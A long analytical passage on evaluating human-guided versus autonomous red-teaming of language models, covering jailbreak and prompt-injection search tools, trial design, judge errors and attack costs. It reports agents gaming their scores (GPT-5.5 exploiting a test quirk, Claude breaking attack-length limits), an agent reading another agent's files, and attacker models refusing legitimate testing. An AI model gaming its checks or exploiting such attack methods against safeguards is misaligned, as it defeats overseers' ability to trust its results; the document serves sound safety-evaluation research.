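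A further experiment tested whether a wider range of human ideas would help. Teams of five agents worked on the jailbreak problem with no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ideas, with seven runs of each type. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but by too little to rule out chance. Five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods as the agents converged on one family of techniques. A person who wants to keep a search broad may have to intervene more than once.

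An automatic rule changed the search more than the human ideas did. In two extra runs, a judge model rejected any proposal it found too predictable. The winning methods became more original, and their scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In open-ended tests, the results were much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy. Steering a program away from its usual approach is an obvious task for a human guide, but here a model did it without anyone watching the run.

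The null result may not carry over to attacks, since some features of the study made a gain from human ideas less likely. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so many guided runs started from a weak method. Chen and colleagues also point out that all the agents had read the same literature, so the comparison tests who should set the direction, not whether human ideas help at all. When they removed the literature survey from agents without internet access, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This drop hints at the value of earlier human work, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than the drop.

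The comparison also favored guidance because it matched the groups on the number of methods and left out the cost of the researchers' time. A researcher cost $150 an hour, and an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so eight hours of a researcher's work would have paid for about 300 hours of an agent's. If the groups had been matched on spending instead, a human idea that produced no gain would have counted as a loss.

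### A library of earlier attacks

*Claudini* appears to support the opposite conclusion. Its agents design attack algorithms for models whose internal workings the attacker can read, and they did far worse when given one earlier human method than when given the full library of 33.

The algorithms scored well and also worked well as attacks. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safeguard classifier published by OpenAI, the best one succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests, while the strongest existing method succeeded on 48%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best agent-designed method succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method, even after automatic tuning.

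*Claudini* traces most of the progress in these algorithms to combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. One of Claude's strongest algorithms merged two of its own earlier variants, both built on the same published attack, and then went through dozens of rounds of tuning. The library mattered so much because the agent mostly recombined existing methods. It also contained working code and past scores, whereas a written proposal like those of Chen's researchers leaves the agent to fill in the details and find out whether the idea works.

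Few ideas were new in their own right, and most of those were ways to escape when the search stalled. One algorithm randomly changed part of its attack after a set number of steps without improvement. Another returned to its best earlier state before making such a change. Users of the Mitsubishi software did something similar by hand when they went back to an earlier solution and tried a different route. To the extent that programs now do this automatically, a human guide who only rescues stalled runs adds less.

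People intervened in a few of the runs, and one intervention is a rare example of correcting an agent mid-run. GPT-5.5, which had only the score to go on, discovered within eight attempts that it could get an excellent score through a quirk of the test, without designing a better attack. The researchers, who knew what the score was for, told it not to pursue the shortcut. Its best later algorithm had a loss of 2.10 on new test cases, compared with 0.04 for the shortcut, so it looked much worse by score alone. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, however, the later algorithm succeeded 92% of the time, while the shortcut succeeded less often than the best existing method, which had a success rate of 82%. Nobody ran the same agent without the correction, so it might have moved on from the shortcut anyway.

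Catching gaming doesn't always require a person. After about 95 experiments in one run, Claude stopped improving its algorithm and began lowering its loss by breaking the rules of the test, for example by using a longer attack than the limit allowed. These gains disappeared when the researchers tested the results on requests the agent hadn't seen. A program that routinely checks its attacks on new requests could catch this by itself. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked at the work of a Claude agent on the same machines and tried to build on it, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. The restart protected the experiment, but it wasn't guidance meant to strengthen the attack and may well have weakened it.

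### Noise on live systems

In October 2026 OWASP, a security organisation that publishes widely used guidance on software flaws, released its *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0*. The guide compares the success, human effort and cost of guided and autonomous AI-assisted attacks on live cybersecurity targets. Both approaches reduced, but did not eliminate, the expertise an attacker needs. Autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while guided attacks could be quieter.

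Noise matters because defenders of a live system can respond. Suppose the bookshop suspends any account after 200 suspicious messages. A guided team that needs 40 messages to get an ending can finish from one account, but a program that needs 400 can't. In a test with no suspensions and a budget of 1,000 messages, both would succeed and the guidance uplift would be zero. Developers usually let their own attackers run without interruption, which is sensible for finding as many weaknesses as possible. But such tests will miss a guide's contribution if it is mainly to reduce noise.

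The OWASP targets are ordinary computer systems, so the finding may not fully apply to attacks on a model's safeguards. A developer can use a classifier to check single messages and can also look for patterns across a whole account. A guide's restraint would help mostly against the account-wide checks.

### Whether written knowledge matters more than live steering

The evidence that written human knowledge helps automated attackers is stronger than the evidence that live steering adds little, though the two claims together could reconcile these results.

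| Study | What people contributed | When | Result against the same program without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klau and colleagues | Choice of which parts to freeze, change or search | During the run | Ten guided minutes worth an average of 61 to 79 unguided |
| *Claudini* | 32 more attack methods, with code and results | Before the run | Loss about 6 to 18 times lower |
| Chen and colleagues | One idea, on top of a survey of the literature | Before the run | No gain |

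*Claudini* and the study by Chen and colleagues both tested knowledge that people had written down before the run, so the difference between them can't be explained by written advice versus live steering. They started from very different amounts of knowledge. *Claudini* took away nearly all of it, while Chen and colleagues added one idea to a great deal of existing knowledge.

A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose each known method has a 10% chance of containing a component that the program needs, independently of the others. A library of 33 methods then has a 96.9% chance of containing it, 87 points more than a single method. A thirty-fourth method raises the chance to 97.2%, adding only 0.3 points even though it is as good as each of the others. Real methods overlap, so the extra one would add even less, but an unpublished idea of a different kind could add far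 more.

The guided-search experiments are the only ones in the table that tested live steering, and they found large gains. But the experiments are old, and their programs had no understanding of the puzzles. The four guides were students who worked for ten minutes at a time and could see the whole problem on a screen. A current automated attacker reads the target's replies, keeps notes and can change its plan. It probably needs less live steering, but neither *Claudini* nor the study by Chen and colleagues measured how much less.

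A better explanation for all three rows is that guidance helps when it supplies something the program lacks. The packing program had no information about which regions were already tight. The *Claudini* agents were good at combining parts, but those with one starting method lacked parts to combine. Chen's agents already had the literature, so a human idea drawn from it gave them little new. The explanation also fits the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, which gained 19 points when it received the design of the defence it faced.

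If this is right, the value of guidance depends more on its content than on its timing. An expert who suggests well-known tricks as seed strategies for Anvil should add almost nothing, whether before or during the run. An expert should add more if they have an unpublished method, know how the target's safeguards work, or can tell when a high score doesn't reflect real success. Some of that knowledge can go into the instructions beforehand. But nobody could have warned GPT-5.5 about its shortcut before it found one, so live steering should matter most when the program does something unexpected that its own checks don't catch.

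## Designing the trial: conditions, people and grading

None of the best-known attack studies compared a program guided by a human with an identical copy working alone. An evaluator could make this comparison in a trial with five conditions that share the same targets, budget and judge. The success rates here are invented for the bookshop example.

| Condition | What a person does | Assistants broken |
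|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | Only the setup that every automated run needs | 50% |
| Human seeds | Writes ten attack ideas before the run, then leaves | 62% |
| Model-written seeds | Nothing extra; a language model writes the ten ideas | 60% |
| Live steering | Watches the run and redirects it, with no ideas beforehand | 65% |
| People alone | Attacks by hand | 45% |

Live steering beats automation alone by 15 points, which is the guidance uplift for help during a run. Human seeds beat automation alone by 12 points, but any list of ideas might have helped. Ten ideas from a model add 10 points, so only 2 of the 12 points depend on a person having written the seeds, and the owner has little reason to pay someone to write them. Live steering beats human seeds by 3 points, which is what the owner gains by having the tester guide the run instead of contributing ideas in advance. People alone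 do 5 points worse than automation alone. The owner needs the people-alone condition for the other two baselines, which are the better of people alone and automation alone, and people and automation working separately.

The model-written list is a fair control only if it matches the human list in everything except its author. It should contain the same number of ideas, at about the same length and in the same format, because Feffer and colleagues found that an automated attacker's success varies with the length of its instructions. The attacker's own model should write the list, using the same briefing as the human testers. If a stronger model wrote it, the condition would also measure the benefit of that model. The test of human ideas in automated alignment research had a similar control, in which agents without a human idea chose their own direction.

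An owner who can run only two conditions should compare automation alone with live steering, and let the guide in the steering condition also write seeds at the start. This comparison measures everything a guide can add during the trial, but it doesn't show which kind of help mattered or whether a model could have supplied it. Comparing people alone with live steering would be a mistake, because that measures what the program adds to people.

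Guides should log each intervention, with the time and the reason, so the evaluator can see what they did differently from the program. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried its protocol on volunteers, concludes that uplift studies should aim for rich description, and that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for them. The researchers argue that regulators don't yet face a yes-or-no decision that depends on such a study. But the bookshop owner must decide whether to hire the tester. However detailed the log, only the unguided runs can show whether the program would have succeeded without an intervention.

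### Assigning targets and people

Suppose the owner has 24 versions of the assistant and 18 testers. Each version faces all five conditions, so an easy version is easy for every condition. The evaluator sorts the testers by skill and then draws lots within each skill band, so that six write seeds, six steer and six attack by hand. Each tester gets four versions, also by lot. Letting testers choose their own role would bring back the self-selection that makes the Crucible data so hard to interpret, and letting them choose their versions might send the best guides to the easiest ones. (How many targets and testers a trial needs is a separate calculation.)

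A trial could have every tester do all three human jobs. This *crossover* design needs fewer people and compares each tester with themselves. Park, Barreto and colleagues (*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026) used one to measure how much AI help adds to human testing. They asked 71 students to find faults in a shopping assistant, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. About half had the help first. On average, 14.2% of a student's attempts succeeded with help and 4.0% without.

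Their results also show the weakness of the design, which is that students who have the AI's help first may carry what they learn from it into the unassisted part. During the assisted 12 minutes, students could send the AI's suggestions or write their own messages. The messages they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they had no AI. Several students said they had begun to copy the style of the suggestions. Park and colleagues do not call this proof that the students learned from the AI.

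Alternating the order doesn't remove this *carry-over*. Suppose a bookshop tester's seeds lead to a 62% success rate if the tester has never used the program, but 66% after a weekend of steering it. Live steering has a 65% success rate in either order. If half the testers write seeds first and half write them second, human seeds average 64%, and the measured advantage of live steering falls from 3 points to 1. The evaluator could use only each tester's first job, but this throws away much of the data. Giving each tester one job is safer when there are enough testers. The program doesn't have this problem, because the evaluator can wipe its memory between runs.

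*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials of how much AI helps people, and much of the advice applies here too. One guideline is to randomise in units that don't influence each other. If the testers work in teams and share tips, the evaluator should assign whole teams to a job. If an attacker carries lessons from one target to the next, the unit is the whole sequence of targets. The evaluator should then allow this memory in every automated condition or in none. If only the guided program could remember what worked on the first target, the evaluator would wrongly credit the human guide with the advantage that memory gave it on the second.

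### Keeping the conditions apart

The target, the attacking model and the judge must stay the same throughout the trial. For the target, this includes its safeguard classifier, its instructions and the setting that controls how random its replies are. If the owner ran automation alone in March and live steering in April, and the developer strengthened the classifier in between, a guide who helped could appear to have added nothing. Testing a saved copy of the target prevents this. When the evaluator can reach the target only through a developer's service, the evaluator should run all five conditions on each assistant within the same few days. The evaluator can also send a fixed set of old attacks every morning. A sudden change in how many succeed would suggest the developer has changed something.

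A run in one condition can affect the results of another. A guide who reads the transcripts of the unguided run starts with the results of a weekend of searching that the guided team didn't do. An agent may find another agent's files on a shared machine, as happened in one of the *Claudini* runs. If the target's developer monitors accounts, a conspicuous run can lead it to suspend an account that another condition needs. Each run therefore needs its own account, storage and copy of the program. Nobody should fix a weakness or announce a result until the last run is over.

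People in the manual condition may also use AI without permission, which *Principles and Guidelines* lists among the main threats to trials of this kind. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether testers in this condition may use scripts or ask a chatbot for ideas, and then check the logs. Some of the people behind the best-known human results almost certainly used scripts.

Refusals by the attacking model can also distort the results. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote a paper on a red-teaming agent from the security firm Dreadnode, describes such refusals in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The agent sometimes mistook legitimate testing for harmful activity and declined to plan it. A human guide can restart the run by rewording the request. If a third of the unguided runs end in a refusal in the first minute, that rewording could account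 for most of the measured uplift, even though the guide has contributed nothing to the attack itself. The evaluator should pick an attacking model that rarely refuses and report any remaining refusals separately.

### Who should guide

Inexperienced guides tend to make guidance look less useful than it is. Most of the students in Park and colleagues' study had never done any red teaming, and 33 of the 71 sent only messages that the AI suggested. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Suppose a bookshop tester behaves like this, and uses a fifth of the budget to read transcripts and approve whatever the program proposes. The guided team is then the program running on four fifths of the budget. It will probably break fewer assistants than the program does on the full budget, so the uplift will be negative. The owner may conclude that guidance is worthless, but the trial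 has only shown that it doesn't help to approve the program's own ideas.

Novices also produce little useful data. In Park and colleagues' study, 35 of the 71 students had no success with or without help, so their results gave no evidence of which condition was better. A trial with novices is still worth running if the evaluator expects novice attackers, but it can't replace a trial with experts.

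Expertise means both skill at attacking models and skill at using an automated attacker, and a tester may have one without the other. A qualifying round on spare targets sorts people better than their CVs do. The evaluator might form three bands: people new to attacking models, people who can beat a moderately guarded target by hand, and people who have beaten a strong one. The evaluator should report each band's results separately, because an average over all three would not show how any one band performed.

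Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better than the Dreadnode agent at long-range planning, social engineering that depends on context, new chains of exploits, and systems that have rarely been attacked. This is a developer's impression, as nobody had formally compared the agent with expert operators. In its main demonstration, one operator launched 674 attacks in about three hours, but there was no unguided run for comparison. The list is still useful for deciding where to look for uplift. A trial made up entirely of familiar chatbot jailbreaks would leave out most of these tasks.

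Guides also need practice with the tool. Someone who doesn't know what the program tries by default will waste time suggesting it. The students in the Mitsubishi experiments trained for two to four hours before guiding ten-minute searches, and learning to guide an attacker that runs all weekend probably takes longer. Guides should practice on spare targets until their results stop improving, or results on the first few targets of the trial will mostly reflect learning. The automated attacker's makers should also tune its settings on the spare targets, so that the guide doesn't get credit for correcting a bad default.

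Pay affects what people try to do. Feffer and colleagues found that some exercises paid $38 for a brief session, while others paid security professionals $2,000 for ten hours. Guides and manual attackers should earn the same bonus for each confirmed success, and the program's scoring function should reward the same thing. A guide on a flat hourly rate may be content to let the program do the work. One remedy is to pay guides a larger bonus for breaking the assistants that automation alone failed to break, without telling them which assistants those are.

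### Wording the instructions

The instructions can change the result as much as the guide does. Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only the attacker's instructions. They started with five texts for human red teamers, which came from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the Korean university KAIST. The 45 rewritten versions covered three kinds of harm at three levels of precision. For each version, the small open model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks and refined them against each of five targets. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After discarding runs in which a model failed to respond properly, the researchers had 20,812 replies.

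| Feature of the instructions | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Precision of the harm: broad, middling, specific | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Length: short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Worked examples: with, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| Definition of the harm: with, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

More precise instructions had opposite effects on different harms, which the averages don't show. For harms to a person's autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with broad instructions to 15.3% with specific ones. For psychological harm, it rose from 20.7% to 22.7%, with a dip to 16.0% at the intermediate level. The researchers suggest that naming a specific harm focuses the search, which helps unless the target guards heavily against that harm or the goal is too narrow. For the last two rows, they suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition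 may trigger a refusal.

The evidence is strongest for precision, because the researchers assigned it by experiment. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which differed in many other ways. With a stronger, proprietary model as the attacker, success rates rose and the overall pattern held, but the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between the five texts. They became significant again without that allowance, so the matter is unsettled. The four features in the table explain only about 6% of the variation in success. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how much wording affects a human guide.

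Even so, the differences of 2 to 7 points are as large as many plausible values of guidance uplift. If the bookshop owner gave worked examples to the guided team but not to the program alone, the trial could show an uplift of 7 points even if the guide did nothing. This kind of mismatch is likely because people and agents customarily get different instructions. In the instructions that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, people often get a list of prohibitions, while agents are often told that no ethical limits apply to them.

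The text that states the goal, the definition of success, the forbidden actions and any examples should therefore be identical, word for word, in every condition. Only the description of each participant's job should differ. Technical lines that a program needs, such as the output format, should be the same in all four automated conditions. Since the effect of precision changed direction from one kind of harm to another, the evaluator should also write three versions of the shared text and use each one equally often in every condition, so that the uplift doesn't depend on a single lucky phrasing.

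The evaluator should let guides rewrite the program's instructions during a run, because this takes little effort and is one of the more promising things a guide can do. But the judge must keep grading against the original goal. Otherwise a guide could change "get the assistant to name the murderer" to "get the assistant to discuss the plot" and achieve many easy successes.

### Deciding what counts as a success

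The evaluator should define success in writing before the first run. For the bookshop, success might mean that the assistant names the right murderer when the tester hasn't already supplied the name. *Principles and Guidelines* also provides a template for the final claim, which the evaluator can adapt: at this budget, live steering by guides of this skill changed the share of these targets that the attacker broke by X percentage points, compared with the same attacker alone. If the evaluator can't fill in everything except the result beforehand, the design is still too vague.

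The definition must include the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries at each, and an older one succeeded on 31% with one try at each. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own test, they sent each of 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that made replies highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported rate of 88%, though under a different judge. A trial of guidance should therefore use the same number of final attacks per target in every condition, however many drafts come before them.

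The goals need checking too. Many of those 160 requests weren't forbidden. Some were for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activity that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy, and judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly didn't. The evaluator should first put each goal to the target as a plain question and drop any that it answers. Every condition would succeed on those goals, which would leave less room for a guide to help.

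Judges make mistakes, and these can distort the uplift even when the judge is equally accurate overall in every condition. Let *p* be the true success rate, *c* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The rate that the judge reports will be, on average,

*c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the mix of errors differs between the targets. On the first, the judge labels 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%.

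The same thing can happen between a guided and an unguided attacker, because a program that optimises a score tends to find the judge's mistakes. Suppose the program alone actually breaks 20% of targets and the guided team breaks 30%. The judge catches 90% of real successes in both conditions. It also counts 20% of the program's failures as successes, but only 5% of the guided team's, because the guide notices false successes and steers away from them. The measured success rates are then 34% for the program alone and 30.5% for the guided team, so a real uplift of 10 points looks like a loss of 3.5 points.

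To correct this, people need to check a sample of the judge's decisions from each condition, including apparent failures as well as apparent successes. The sample gives estimates of *c* and *f* for that condition, and the true rate is then

*p* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For the two conditions above, this correction recovers 20% and 30%. Estimates from a small sample will be rough, so improving the judge is better than relying on a large correction. The judge should also be a different model from the attacker, since models tend to favour their own output. The Dreadnode demonstration used the same model for both jobs because more heavily guarded models refused the work.

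Judges should not know which condition an attack came from. In Park and colleagues' study, students graded their own attempts. In the assisted condition, an AI pointed out possible faults before the student decided, and it flagged 275 of the 310 messages. Students rated 43% of the assisted messages as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones. Part of the rise in their success rate could therefore come from seeing the AI's opinion, and the researchers recommend that experts grade such conversations without knowing the condition. In a trial of guidance, the evaluator should remove the guide's notes, shuffle the transcripts from all conditions and, where possible, show the judge only the goal and the target's reply, because the style of an attack can reveal who wrote it.

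Finally, the evaluator should replay each successful attack on a fresh copy of the target, perhaps ten times, and count it only if it works at least five times. Without replay, the side that sends more messages benefits more from flukes. If an ineffective message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a forbidden answer, a program that sends 10,000 of them will almost certainly get one, while a guided team that sends 500 has a 39% chance. Almost none of these flukes would pass the replay test.

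### When findings are not attacks

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, show how badly raw counts can mislead. They adapted Go-Explore, a search algorithm that records the situations it has reached and returns to the less-visited ones to explore further. Their target was an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, with tools for files, email, web access and running commands. Some of the files contained planted instructions. Any episode that set off an automatic detector counted as a *finding*. To count as a *verified attack*, an episode also had to show that reading planted instructions caused the agent to immediately take a dangerous action, and that the action succeeded. Between 70% and 90% of the findings were false alarms.

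| Version of the program | Running time | Findings | Verified attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 90 seconds | 2 | 0 |
| With prompts aimed at particular tools | 90 seconds | 13 | 1 |
| With bonus points for suspicious behaviour | 90 seconds | 18 | 0 |
| Three simple agents, results pooled | 3 × 60 seconds | 7 | 3 |
| One agent with enhancements | 180 seconds | 26 | 5 |

False alarms can exaggerate the benefit of human guidance or hide it. The aimed prompts, a kind of seed strategy, led the program to report more than six times as many findings, but they added only one verified attack, which could easily be luck. The bonus points, which are an automatic method, produced 18 findings to the aimed prompts' 13, but all 18 were false alarms, and the only real attack in the 90-second runs came from the prompts.

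The share of findings that were real ranged from none with the bonus points to 43% for the three pooled agents, so each condition needs its own checks rather than one discount applied to every count. The paper also lists 10 to 20 findings and one or two real attacks for manual red teaming, but these are typical figures from the literature, not results of the experiment.

Chance made the comparisons even less reliable. A program like this makes random choices, which are determined by a starting number called a random seed (unrelated to a seed strategy). Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of the program with the same five random seeds. One version produced 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings, and the other produced 2, 0, 1, 3 and 3. The first version produced eight times as many findings as the second with the first random seed, but one fewer with the last. All the runs in the table used the first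 random seed, apart from any variation within the pooled agents, so even the verified counts might be different with another. If an evaluator runs each condition only once, the differences between conditions may be due mostly to the random seed.

The strict definition of a verified attack also has a drawback, because it requires recognisable command phrases in the planted text, followed immediately by the dangerous act. A skilled guide might write something that reads like an ordinary note and takes effect several steps later. The definition would reject that attack however much damage it did, and the trial would miss what the guide added. A judge who checks whether the agent deleted the file, and whether its user had asked for that, would count both kinds of attack.

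## Setting equal budgets and pricing the attack

A fair trial gives the guided team and the unguided program the same budget, but the winner can depend on how the evaluator measures that budget. Suppose three attackers each try to get the same bookshop assistant to reveal a book's ending. A query costs 10 cents and a tester costs $150 an hour.

| Attacker | Queries needed | Hours needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
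| Program alone | 4,000 | 5 | $400 |
| Guided team | 500 | 3 | $500 |
| Tester by hand | 60 | 8 | $1,206 |

The winner depends on which budget is equal. The human tester wins with equal queries, the guided team with equal hours, and the program with equal money. Counting queries leaves out a person's thinking time, and counting hours leaves out how many copies of a program can run at once. Anvil's 235-fold advantage over human experts is measured only in queries, and 智东西 gives no price for either side.

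Money is the best measure for most decisions, because an attacker can spend it on either people or computing. Hours matter more when the developer has two days left before a release, and queries matter more when the target's owner limits them.

### The cost formula

The cost of an attack is

C = F + wh + pq

where *F* is the fixed cost, *w* the hourly wage, *h* the hours people work, *p* the price per query and *q* the number of queries. The price per query should include the attacking model's computing as well as whatever the target charges.

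The cost of building the tool and training the guides belongs in *F*, which an evaluator should divide by the number of targets the tool will attack. Failed runs belong in *h* and *q*, because an attacker who succeeds on one target in five pays for all five.

The attack's cost should include any judging the attacker needs to decide what to do next, but not grading after the run, which is the evaluator's expense. The judging an attacker needs can cost more than the search. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months and that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. If a review takes half an hour at $150 an hour, reviewing the other 23,000 would cost about $1.7 million. Model judges are cheaper but not free, so a program that produces many false successes also costs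 more to judge.

Banned accounts add to the price per query. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that classifiers help the company decide when to take enforcement action. If the bookshop in the earlier example bans accounts after 200 suspicious messages and a new account costs $20, the program's 4,000 queries use up 20 accounts, which raises its cost from $400 to $800. The guided team needs three accounts, so its cost rises only from $500 to $560, making it the cheapest of the three. OWASP has found that autonomous agents are often noisier than guided attacks, so a difference like this could occur in practice. A developer that tests its own model pays nothing for accounts, so it needs to add an estimate of their cost to know what an outsider would pay.

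### A worked example

Suppose the program alone breaks 45% of assistants at a cost of $2,000 each. Adding ten hours of an expert's time per assistant, at $150 an hour, raises the cost to $3,500 each and the success rate to 60%, an apparent gain of 15 points. But the program alone breaks 57% when it also gets $3,500 per assistant, so the gain at equal cost is only 3 points.

The owner can also compare what each extra success costs. The expert costs $1,500 per assistant and raises the chance of a break by 0.15, so one more broken assistant costs $1,500 / 0.15 = $10,000 on average. Spending the same $1,500 on more automation raises the chance by 0.12, so one more broken assistant costs $12,500. Guidance is slightly better value, but if finding one more vulnerable assistant is worth only $8,000 to the owner, neither option is worth buying.

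The choice depends on the wage. Suppose each doubling of the program's budget adds 15 points, which fits the figures above.

| Expert's hourly rate | Cost of the guided team | Guided team | Program alone at that cost | Gain from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $53 | $2,530 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| $150 | $3,500 | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| $200 | $4,000 | 60% | 60% | None |
| $300 | $5,000 | 60% | 65% | −5 points |

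All of these rates are realistic. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) cites average pay of $53.09 an hour for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, and reports that the firms employing them typically charge $100 to $300 an hour. An attacker who does the work personally may be closer to the first figure, while an owner who hires a firm pays the second. Whether the same guide is worth the money could therefore depend on who is paying.

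The choice also depends on how quickly the program's success rate rises with spending. If the rate levels off and reaches only 48% at $3,500, guidance is 12 points better at equal cost, and an extra break from more automation costs $50,000. If the rate reaches 62% at $3,500, guidance is 2 points worse.

Ten hours may not be the right amount of guidance either. Suppose the expert's first two hours add 8 points and the remaining eight add 7. An owner who buys only the first two hours has $3,200 left for the program, which breaks about 55% by itself on that budget and about 63% with the expert's help. This beats both spending the whole budget on the program and buying all ten hours. Evaluators should use spare targets to find a good split between expert and program before the trial, because a poor split can make useful guidance look worthless.

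The budget multiple *k* in the original example is $4,000 / $3,500, or about 1.14, if the tool already exists. If both sides also had to pay $10,000 per assistant to build it, *k* would fall to about 1.04. Adding the same fixed cost to both sides doesn't change the difference between their totals, but it moves the ratio closer to 1. Anyone publishing *k* should therefore state whether it includes the cost of building the tool.

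### What automated attacks cost

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how many model calls several automated attackers used on 240 harmful requests. The paper's own system reads research papers, writes new attacks from them, and records which combinations have worked. PAIR has one model repeatedly rewrite a request, and TAP explores many rewrites at once. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a store of strategies in a long preparation phase. The table gives results against Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. The counts include calls to any model, including the attacker's own, and the last column divides the preparation calls among the 240 requests.

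| Method | Requests that succeeded | Calls per request | Calls to prepare | Total calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 82 | 17 |
| PAIR | 60% | 26 | None listed | 43 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 8 | 60,000 | 385 |
| TAP | 60% | 762 | None listed | 1,270 |

AutoDAN-Turbo needs the fewest calls per request, but its preparation adds many more. If a tester used it on more than about 17,000 requests, it would need fewer calls per success than AutoRedTeamer. The ranking by time is different. AutoRedTeamer took 1.1 minutes per request and PAIR took 0.4, so PAIR produced successes about twice as fast, even though it used more calls for each.

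How many more calls one attack needs per success than another also depends on the target, so a ratio measured on an easy target is a poor guide to a hard one. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28% of requests with 12 calls per request, while PAIR succeeded on 4% with 25. PAIR therefore needed nearly 15 times as many calls per success, compared with 2.5 times as many against the weaker Llama model.

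Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the choice of next attack matters. Against GPT-4o, the full system used 19,000 tokens (the word fragments that model providers charge for) per request and succeeded on 69% of requests, or about 28,000 tokens per success. Without its memory, it used 26,000 tokens per request and succeeded on 43%, or about 60,000 per success. When it chose attacks at random, it used 23,000 per request and succeeded on 12%, or about 192,000 per success. A human guide might make this choice instead, which would save much more money for the random version than for the one that already learns from its results.

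In another test, the system succeeded on 75% of requests against Llama when seeded with only four human-devised attacks, 78% with only attacks it had written itself, and 82% with both. (The paper's text gives 86% for both at one point.) The human attacks therefore added about 4 points to a system that could already write its own. They had all been published, so they cost the researchers almost nothing, but an expert's new attacks would have to add enough to justify the expert's wage.

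### Equal iterations, unequal bills

*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, Brazilian security symposium SBSeg, 2026) gave three attack programs 500 iterations per goal against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. GPTFuzzer starts with 25 jailbreak templates written by people and has a model vary them. PAPILLON also has a model vary its templates, but starts with none. AttnGCG uses the target's internal workings to optimise a string of text.

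| Program | Goals reached, out of 18 | Running time | Queries to the target | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | $2.70 |
| AttnGCG | 1 | 6 h 26 min | Not reported | None |

PAPILLON sent fewer queries than GPTFuzzer because it stopped on each goal once it succeeded, but its fees were almost six times as high. GPTFuzzer tries each new template on all 18 goals, whereas PAPILLON writes each template for a single goal. PAPILLON also uses a paid model to judge its results. Of its 16,858 paid requests, 9,033 went to the model that varies the templates, so the judge apparently accounted for nearly half. The gap widens when failures are counted, to 3 cents per goal reached for GPTFuzzer and 68 cents for PAPILLON.

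These fees leave out most of the cost. All three programs ran on a powerful graphics server, which the researchers did not price. At $2 an hour for the server, GPTFuzzer would have cost about $6.80, PAPILLON $14.30 and AttnGCG $12.90. PAPILLON would have cost about twice as much as GPTFuzzer instead of six times as much, and AttnGCG, which looks free in the table, would have cost nearly as much as PAPILLON.

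The other missing cost is the human work behind GPTFuzzer's 25 templates. If each took an expert an hour at $150, they cost $3,750, or about 8,000 times the model fees. They are free to download, but a tester who needs new ones for a better-guarded model has to pay someone to write them. Martignago and colleagues suggest giving PAPILLON the same templates in future work. Running PAPILLON with and without them would measure how much the human-written templates add. Comparing PAPILLON with GPTFuzzer can't measure this because the two programs differ in other ways.

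With only 18 goals, each one is worth 5.6 percentage points, and the researchers didn't check the judge's verdicts by hand. GPTFuzzer probably does beat PAPILLON on this target, but the exact size of its lead is unreliable.

### The price of an agent-hour

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports what more capable agents cost. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent a total of 800 hours looking for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Tokens and model training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days.

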